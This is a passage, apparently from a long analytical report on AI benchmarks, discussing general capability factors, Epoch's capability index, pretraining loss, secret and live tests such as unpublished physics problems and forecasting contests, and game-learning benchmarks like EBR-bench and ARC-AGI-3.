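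Real benchmarks correlate about this strongly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only slightly lower for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for benchmarks in the same category (0.79). (A methods note on the same page gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

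Principal component analysis looks at all the tests together. It searches for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, which is called the first component, and calculates how much of the total variation that sum captures. It then looks for a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. In the simplest case, where each of K tests has the same correlation r with every other, the first component's share is

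share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores across five tests and 51% across 40. It would explain 20% across five tests that were completely uncorrelated. A large share is therefore weaker evidence of one general ability when it comes from only a few tests.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variation in scores across a large collection of benchmarks. The comparable share for human mental tests is typically 40 to 60%. The weights on the most important benchmarks are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so no single subject dominates. However, many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases,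 which may have made the shared pattern look somewhat stronger.

### A second dimension called "Claudiness"

The second component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. It gives positive weights to tests where a model operates a computer, works in a simulated company or plays the factory-building game Factorio. Its negative weights are on two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's analyst at first described the component as good at agent tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague pointed out that this described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

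Epoch AI uses this finding to compare two explanations of the general factor, though benchmark results look much the same under both. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves results on everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to work on individually, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the necessary training.

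Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the same result would appear if models had one strong general ability and a few specialities. Labs' heavy spending on training environments for particular occupations seems to be better evidence, since labs would have less reason to buy such varied practice if every skill came from one ability. This spending isn't conclusive evidence either, because practice in one occupation may also help in others, as the Surge AI experiments suggest.

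Whether one general ability explains the scores matters most for work that no lab has trained for. If it does, a model with a high average score should also do well on that work. If scores instead rise together because labs train for many kinds of tasks, the average mainly describes the work that labs have already paid to improve, and progress would slow if they stopped paying.

### What happens when old and new models are pooled

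Pooling models from different years can make two tests correlate even if they rank models of the same generation differently. Suppose three old models score 20, 22 and 24 on one test and 24, 22 and 20 on another. Three newer models score 70, 72 and 74 on the first test and 74, 72 and 70 on the second. The tests rank the models within each generation in opposite orders, but the Pearson correlation between the scores of all six models is 0.99. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures because one of its benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025.

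In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line, so a model counted as good only if it beat the score expected for its release date. He also analysed models from shorter periods separately.

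| Models compared | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All periods, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All periods, time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

After Krakauer removed the time trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. The general factor is therefore not a product of pooling, although pooling had made it look stronger than it is.

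Krakauer also claims that the general factor weakened during 2024, as labs began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share fell further, to 64%, for models released from September 2024 onwards. The evidence for a decline is weak. The 64% comes from four models, and the other two periods contain only seven or eight each. A second component failed Krakauer's significance test in every period with enough models to check. Saturation could also produce a decline. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and HumanEval. When the real differences between models on a test shrink, noise makes up more of the variation in scores, and the test's correlations with other tests fall.

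Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself would produce such a result. When a component weights five tests almost equally, each model's leftovers must add up to about zero, so a positive leftover on one test has to be offset by negative ones on others. Five equally variable sets of leftovers would have an average correlation of −0.25 even if no trade-off existed.

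Scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated after accounting for general ability, as were scores on GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that there are narrower abilities beneath the general one, perhaps one for hard reasoning and another for routine procedures, but 19 models are too few to confirm it.

### Model size and shared preparation

A general factor can also reflect model size. Larger models usually do better on almost everything, so a set of small and large models will produce a strong general factor even if they were all released in the same month. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, argues that the usual statistical methods mostly measure model size. Psychologists' methods have no term for size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. The methods computer scientists use to predict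 scores from earlier scores have a similar problem, and they also don't account for measurement error.

Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and these abilities, plus measurement error, determine its scores. After allowing for complexity, it fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than the psychologists' approach did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than the computer scientists' approach did.

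The general factor can still be real. If larger models really are better at most things, size is one cause of general capability. But the factor is less useful for choosing between models of similar size. The experiments on equal preparation also showed this limit, with tests agreeing much less about models with 7 to 8 billion parameters than about the whole group.

Shared preparation is a more serious problem, because it can produce a general factor even when there is no general ability. The table shows four invented models from labs with different training budgets. Each lab prepares its model equally for the mathematics and coding tests, and none prepares for the third.

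| Model | Points from preparation | Mathematics, before and after | Coding, before and after | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 → 50 | 40 → 40 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 40 → 50 | 40 → 50 | 55 |
| C | 20 | 50 → 70 | 50 → 70 | 55 |
| D | 30 | 40 → 70 | 50 → 80 | 45 |

The correlation between mathematics and coding scores is zero before preparation and 0.95 afterwards, when a first component would capture 97% of the variation in the two tests. That component mostly reflects how much each lab spent, although it would look like general ability. Model D has the highest average on the two prepared tests but ties for last on the third, and scores on the third test are unrelated to scores on either of the others.

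Preparation can also hide a general factor if one lab trains its models for mathematics and another for coding. This seems to have been the main effect among the smaller open models that Zhang and colleagues studied, since the first component grew after they gave every model the same practice. The pattern may be different for the leading labs, because all of them can afford training environments for most of the popular tests.

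To distinguish the explanations, Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning tasks, is perhaps the closest to such a test in Epoch AI's data. Its weight in the first component is 0.26, close to the weights of the popular coding and mathematics tests. So the models that lead on other tests tend to do well on WeirdML too, which is hard to explain by preparation for the popular tests alone.

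### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the single-factor idea into practice by combining about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. Individual benchmarks saturate too soon to cover several generations of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which joins easy and hard tests into a single scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

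expected score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that explains saturation. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. With an illustrative slope of 0.1, the expected scores are:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −10 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 95% |

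If the slope were 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty would score 88%, so the benchmark would saturate after much less progress.

When the same model takes several tests, its scores let us compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose model X scores 73% on test P and 27% on test Q, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. P's difficulty must then be 10 points below X's capability, and Q's 10 points above it. If model Y has taken only Q and scored 50%, its capability equals Q's difficulty. That is 20 points above P's difficulty, so we can estimate that Y would score 88% on P. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

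Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Equal gaps are meant to represent equal improvements anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score, and that score can change slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models.

The index separates model generations better than it separates close rivals. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. The interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 149.0 to 157.0, which includes both other models' scores. The first version of GPT-4o was clearly behind all three at 128.3.

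Combining many tests also reduces the effect of preparing for any one of them. With a slope of 0.1, raising a score from 50% to 60% looks like a 4-point gain in capability. If a developer does this on one of ten equally weighted tests, the model's index rises by only about 0.4 points, but doing it on all ten raises the index by the full 4. Like the averages on other leaderboards, the index therefore offers little protection against a developer that trains for the whole set. Epoch AI acknowledges that optimising for benchmarks can inflate the index. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case their scores understate how far those models trail closed ones.

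### Faster progress since 2024

Because the index covers several generations of models, Epoch AI can use it to check whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI took the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. In the best fit, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. If the best model scored 50% on a test with a slope of 0.1, the best score a year later would be about 70% at the old pace and 82% at the new one.

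The size and date of the change are uncertain because only 17 models set a new record in those four years. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added three more measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on a newer version of WeirdML. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon, and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines best described progress on each of these, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

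WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not emphasised in RL. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and labs have trained hardest. Epoch AI warns that the speedup may be less general than it looks.

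The WeirdML results suggest that the general factor is more reliable for ranking models than for tracking how fast they improve. Models that are ahead on popular tests also tend to be ahead on WeirdML, an unusual test, but the recent speedup on popular tests did not clearly extend to it.

Some observers think AI progress sped up again in late 2025 because AI agents had begun to help develop new models. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers another explanation based on each lab's record. OpenAI's growth on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If the overall frontier had sped up twice, it should now be moving about four times as fast as before, but each lab's growth doubled only once. nostalgebraist therefore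 suspects that Anthropic simply switched to large-scale RL later than OpenAI did.

This reading is plausible, but the data for a single lab are sparse, and two changes of similar size can have different causes. Outsiders also cannot see much of the relevant evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal information but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

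### Measuring progress without benchmarks

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a measure of progress that does not come from benchmarks. The measure is pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Measuring it involves no answer format to practise or grader to satisfy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

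OpenAI released perplexity figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to them. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The trend in OpenAI's pre-training loss did not change in 2024, when its ECI scores began rising faster, so the faster rise probably came mainly from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer. The loss's faster fall in 2026 can't come from RL practice on test-like tasks, because the figures describe models before RL. It may still overstate general progress, because adding more or better code to the training text could make a model better at predicting code without improving it as much at other things.

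Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But his main objection to using loss as a limit on AI development is that it leaves out reinforcement learning (RL).

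Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the capabilities index, the AECI, which uses both internal and public benchmarks. The table's figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

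GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

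So loss misses a large part of what makes recent models useful. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of those 22 points is general capability, because the index consists of benchmarks and RL is also the stage in which labs train models on tasks that resemble them. A gain on both measures is stronger evidence of general capability than a gain on either alone. Anthropic's data include one such case, according to 机器之心's Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the capability index.

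Loss also has problems. According to oaoage, Kaplan notes that each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A lab could also change its loss by adjusting the training mix or the evaluation format. And a limit on loss might push labs towards RL, which could be riskier. Anthropic instead proposes to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

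### Profiles instead of a single number

A single index can hide differences that matter to a user. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI in September 2026, at 166, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering ones. A company choosing a coding agent could pick the wrong model if it relied on the overall score.

Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general index of 160. A model gets an index in a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks. Because these indices use fewer tests, they are noisier and easier to raise by preparing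 for a few benchmarks.

ADeLe, a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from individual questions instead of total scores. A language model follows written descriptions of the levels to rate each question on 18 scales of demand, such as different kinds of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers then measure how a tested model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives them a profile of its abilities. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks.

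Suppose a legal question rates 4 for knowledge of law and 1 for logical reasoning, while a puzzle rates 0 for law and 4 for reasoning. A model that usually fails the first and solves the second probably lacks legal knowledge, which an average of the two scores would hide. The ratings can also show that a test is mislabeled, such as a reasoning test that mostly demands specialist knowledge. Because the scales describe demands rather than particular tests, the researchers can use a model's profile to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly, including one from a benchmark not used to build the profile.

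That makes ADeLe easier to prove wrong than a single index. A model that had only been trained for the original tests would get a profile that overstated its abilities, and then do worse than predicted on new questions with the same ratings. The check works only if the new questions are new to the model.

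## Tests with hidden, new or still unanswered questions

To check a prediction about how a model will do on new questions, evaluators need questions it has not seen. They can keep their questions secret, replace them regularly, or ask questions that nobody can answer yet. These designs limit memorisation to different degrees, but none of them stops labs from training models on similar tasks.

### Keeping the questions secret

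Evaluators keep a private test's questions off the web, so models don't see them in ordinary training text and nobody can write paraphrases to train on. But evaluators usually describe the test and publish a few samples, because readers need this information to judge what a score means. A developer can use the samples to build practice tasks with the same subject, format and grading, which is one way a private benchmark can saturate as fast as a public one.

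Using a secret question also partly exposes it. The leading closed models run on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but its staff or its models may be able to work them out. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether it has.

Keeping questions secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch AI took 19 months to correct FrontierMath, and outside mathematicians could not have caught most of the errors sooner because they had never seen the questions.

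### Renewing and generating questions

If a question is based on something published after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have read the answer. *PHYRD* (2026) introduces a physics benchmark built on this idea. It has 63 problems that require a model to derive published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Its makers plan to add dated problems from new research, and they must recheck the physical assumptions, reference derivations and scoring rules for each update.

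Replacing a test's questions also makes it harder to track progress over time. Suppose a model scores 60% on January's questions and its successor scores 70% on June's. If an unchanged older model goes from 40% to 50% on the same two sets, June's questions were probably easier and the successor may be no better. Evaluators therefore have to keep running old models on new questions. A new test written to match an old one's difficulty, such as GSM1k, reduces this problem, but it also keeps the old test's format.

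Software can produce new questions much more cheaply. In the earlier bakery problem, where a shop sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, a program could replace 48 with any even number from 2 to 1,000. That gives 500 questions, too many to be worth memorising, but multiplying the morning number by 1.5 solves them all. If the program is public, a developer can use it to produce unlimited training tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 benchmarks built from templates and 46 others.

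### Unpublished physics calculations

Experts can also write questions whose answers they have never published. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 57 new physics problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, and the models failed to solve most of the research-level ones. Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The table shows how many each AI agent solved.

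| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. The experts rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra had been right in all of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in leading physics benchmarks, where experts regraded answers and found faulty evaluations and scores close to saturation. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it. This is probably a small concern here, since a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as an expert by chance.

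The result is much better evidence of how accurate the agents are than of which one is best. If we treat the 50 problems as a random sample of such calculations, 49 correct answers imply a success rate of at least 89% at the 95% confidence level. But Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 with web search comes from three problems, and two equally good models would produce a split this one-sided one time in four. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once in each setting.

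Leaked answers probably don't explain Astra's score, but Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks entirely because some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Familiarity with the methods is a more plausible explanation, since many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, though they changed it enough that the old answer didn't help in guessing the new one. One problem required reworking a paper's equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to fit four dimensions, then solving them numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

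Most agents did nearly as well without web search, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. The successful agents could also adapt what they had memorised, as a physicist does in a routine research calculation. The test therefore shows that they can extend known methods, but none of its problems requires a new theory. Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-defined calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing such questions and at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard.

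Chandra and colleagues have since published all 50 problems, so later models may train on them. First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians, avoids this by using new problems in each round. The best AI system scored 6 out of 10 in the second round, in June 2026, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). First Proof requires full proofs, which are much harder to grade than numerical answers. After attempting all ten problems in the first round, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether a proof was correct without expert review.

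### Forecasting events that have not happened

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about the future. People and AI systems can both enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus with new topical questions each week. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before.

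In a separate Metaculus comparison with a closer result, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the result shows only that neither team was far ahead. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Both teams answer the same questions, so the professionals provide a fixed baseline even though the questions change every season.

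The individual rankings look less favourable to AI. Professionals took the top four places. They held only six of the top ten, however, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The near tie therefore applies to the best AI forecasting systems, and a typical bot was much weaker.

Forecasting contests need many questions because even a good forecast often looks bad afterwards. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is

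score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a series of events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The first does better by 0.07 when an event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, for an average advantage of only 0.01. It would take about 320 independent questions for that advantage to reach 1.96 standard errors.

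Even when nobody knows the answer, there may be a good public estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecaster receives the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined results for 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat that price, so a program that simply repeated it would have been hard to beat on those questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to markets will overreact whenever the market does. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the results on market questions make its concern reasonable.

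Waiting for events also takes time, so some evaluators ask models to predict past events and withhold later information. The forecasting company FutureSearch acknowledges that this favours models trained closer to the dates in question. Even if such a model doesn't know the outcome, it knows the recent news better and can search more effectively. In live contests, no model can know the outcome, though recently trained models may still have an advantage.

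Developers can practise for live forecasting contests by training on old questions whose outcomes are now known. Many leading entries are specialised systems built by startups, and the blogger Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models are about six months behind them. Alexander also notes that it is not yet clear how well AI forecasters do on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Success at forecasting is good evidence of skill at weighing information about current events, but we can't assume that this skill extends to every kind of forecast, let alone to other tasks.

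### Open research problems

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution to leak. If a lab practises heavily on open problems and its model then solves more of them, the solutions are still new and valuable mathematics. Open problems are therefore the strongest of these tests against the objection that a score reflects only preparation.

The main weakness of such evidence is that developers can leave out their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The cost per solution would have been up to $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems in total, but up to $200,000 if it had tried 1,000,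 and ten proofs from 1,000 problems would imply a much less reliable model than ten from 20.

OpenAI gave more detail in October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%, but it includes problems on which the model made substantial progress without solving them. It also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, or 3%, but we can't use the two rates to measure progress because the models and problems were different.

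The number of attempts at each problem also matters, because a model that rarely succeeds can still find a solution if it tries often enough. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, so repeated attempts were not the main explanation. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs.

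An independent list of problems, fixed in advance, prevents a developer from choosing the denominator. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such list, with mathematicians' judgements of how significant each problem is. To make grading practical, Epoch AI looks for problems whose solutions a computer could verify even though nobody has found one yet. An old example shows how this can work. Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power, until a computer search in 1966 found that

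27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

These numbers were hard to find, but anyone with a calculator can check them. The drawback is that problems that are hard to solve but easy to check are more common in some fields than others, and Epoch AI's first set leaned towards combinatorics and number theory.

Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may have seen it in training. Epoch AI suggests comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. The list then gets shorter as models improve, and the remaining problems are probably the hardest, so a stronger model could solve a smaller share of the shorter list than its predecessor did of the original.

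The new proofs and the physics results make it very hard to argue that high scores in mathematics and science reflect only leaked answers. But mathematics, numerical physics and forecasting all have answers that a computer or an expert can check, or that become known later. Checkable answers also make good training rewards, and labs have trained heavily on mathematics in particular. Progress may be slower in work such as negotiating a contract or managing staff, where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right.

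### Who could hold secret tests

An independent evaluator could write secret tests, but would need funding from someone other than the developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received many of its problems and solutions in return. If a test task costs as much as a training task ($200 to $2,000), 500 new tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Replacing all 500 every quarter would cost $400,000 to $4 million a year, which is small compared with what labs spend on training but large for a research group.

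Some tests are much cheaper because the evaluator doesn't need to write reference answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers $175,000 a year in prizes for its bot tournaments, and the correct answers depend on how events turn out. In TheoPhysEval, running all five agents with and without web search cost about $1,200 in total. Money was less scarce than the time of the roughly 30 physicists who contributed problems.

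Government institutes could pay for secret tests with public money, and may be better able to protect questions about dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks. They might also persuade developers to run models on computers that the developers can't monitor. But a government may want its own country's companies to do well, and outsiders can't check a test that stays secret. An institute could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions beforehand, which is a short code that reveals nothing useful about them but would change if anyone edited them. The institute could later release the questions and prove that it hadn't altered them.

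A third option is a rotating panel, in which different experts write each round of questions. The panel would test every model at the same time, then publish the questions and answers so anyone could check them for mistakes. This avoids relying on long-term secrecy or on one group's idea of a good question, and it gives developers less of a fixed template to practise. The panel could reuse a small hidden set of questions to compare one round with the next, replacing part of it each time. Developers would have to submit their models by a common deadline, because later models might have trained on the published questions.

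## Tests of learning, long projects and effects on real work

New questions stop a model from recalling answers, but a developer can still train it on the same kind of question. Some evaluators therefore measure results that are harder to improve through narrow training: whether a model improves during the test, whether it can complete a project that would take a person days, and whether people finish their own work faster when they use it.

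### Learning a board game

In EBR-bench, which Epoch AI released in July 2026, models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would have to learn it during the test. The benchmark uses a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. Each model gets the rulebook and can keep notes between playthroughs, and only its last few playthroughs count toward its score.

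At first the models did not learn. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start, and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. The game's main hazard, fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and each in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and a random player loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they played better from the start, so a chart of scores over time would have shown progress even though the models' ability to learn had not improved.

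To isolate learning, Epoch AI began comparing each model's usual score with its score when it had only two playthroughs:

learning gain = score with ten playthroughs − score with two playthroughs

In summer 2026 the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

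A developer would find this gain harder to inflate than the score. A model that had studied the game in training would also play better in the two-playthrough run, so the gain would stay about the same or shrink. Training a model to take useful notes over many attempts at other games would increase the gain, but that skill might also help outside games. Epoch AI thinks focused training could plausibly raise scores on EBR-bench and that labs have probably not made such training a priority.

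A model can also raise its score through one trick. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. This was a legitimate way to win, since the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip most of the planning the benchmark was meant to test.

For the human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its staff's networks, two of whom dropped out. It paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses, for up to 60 hours. The best models now do better on average than the median participant. But scores depend heavily on how much text a model can accumulate before its software summarizes it. Lowering that limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and cut Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, concluded that the setup probably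 understates what models can learn. Epoch AI treats the game as a proxy for learning on the job, though one game is weak evidence about jobs in general.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, took a similar approach with a large set of small games. In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

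level score = (typical human's moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human baseline. When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, next to the same models' scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

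| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

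The leading models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. Until then, it showed differences between models that the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not show. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, for example, are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

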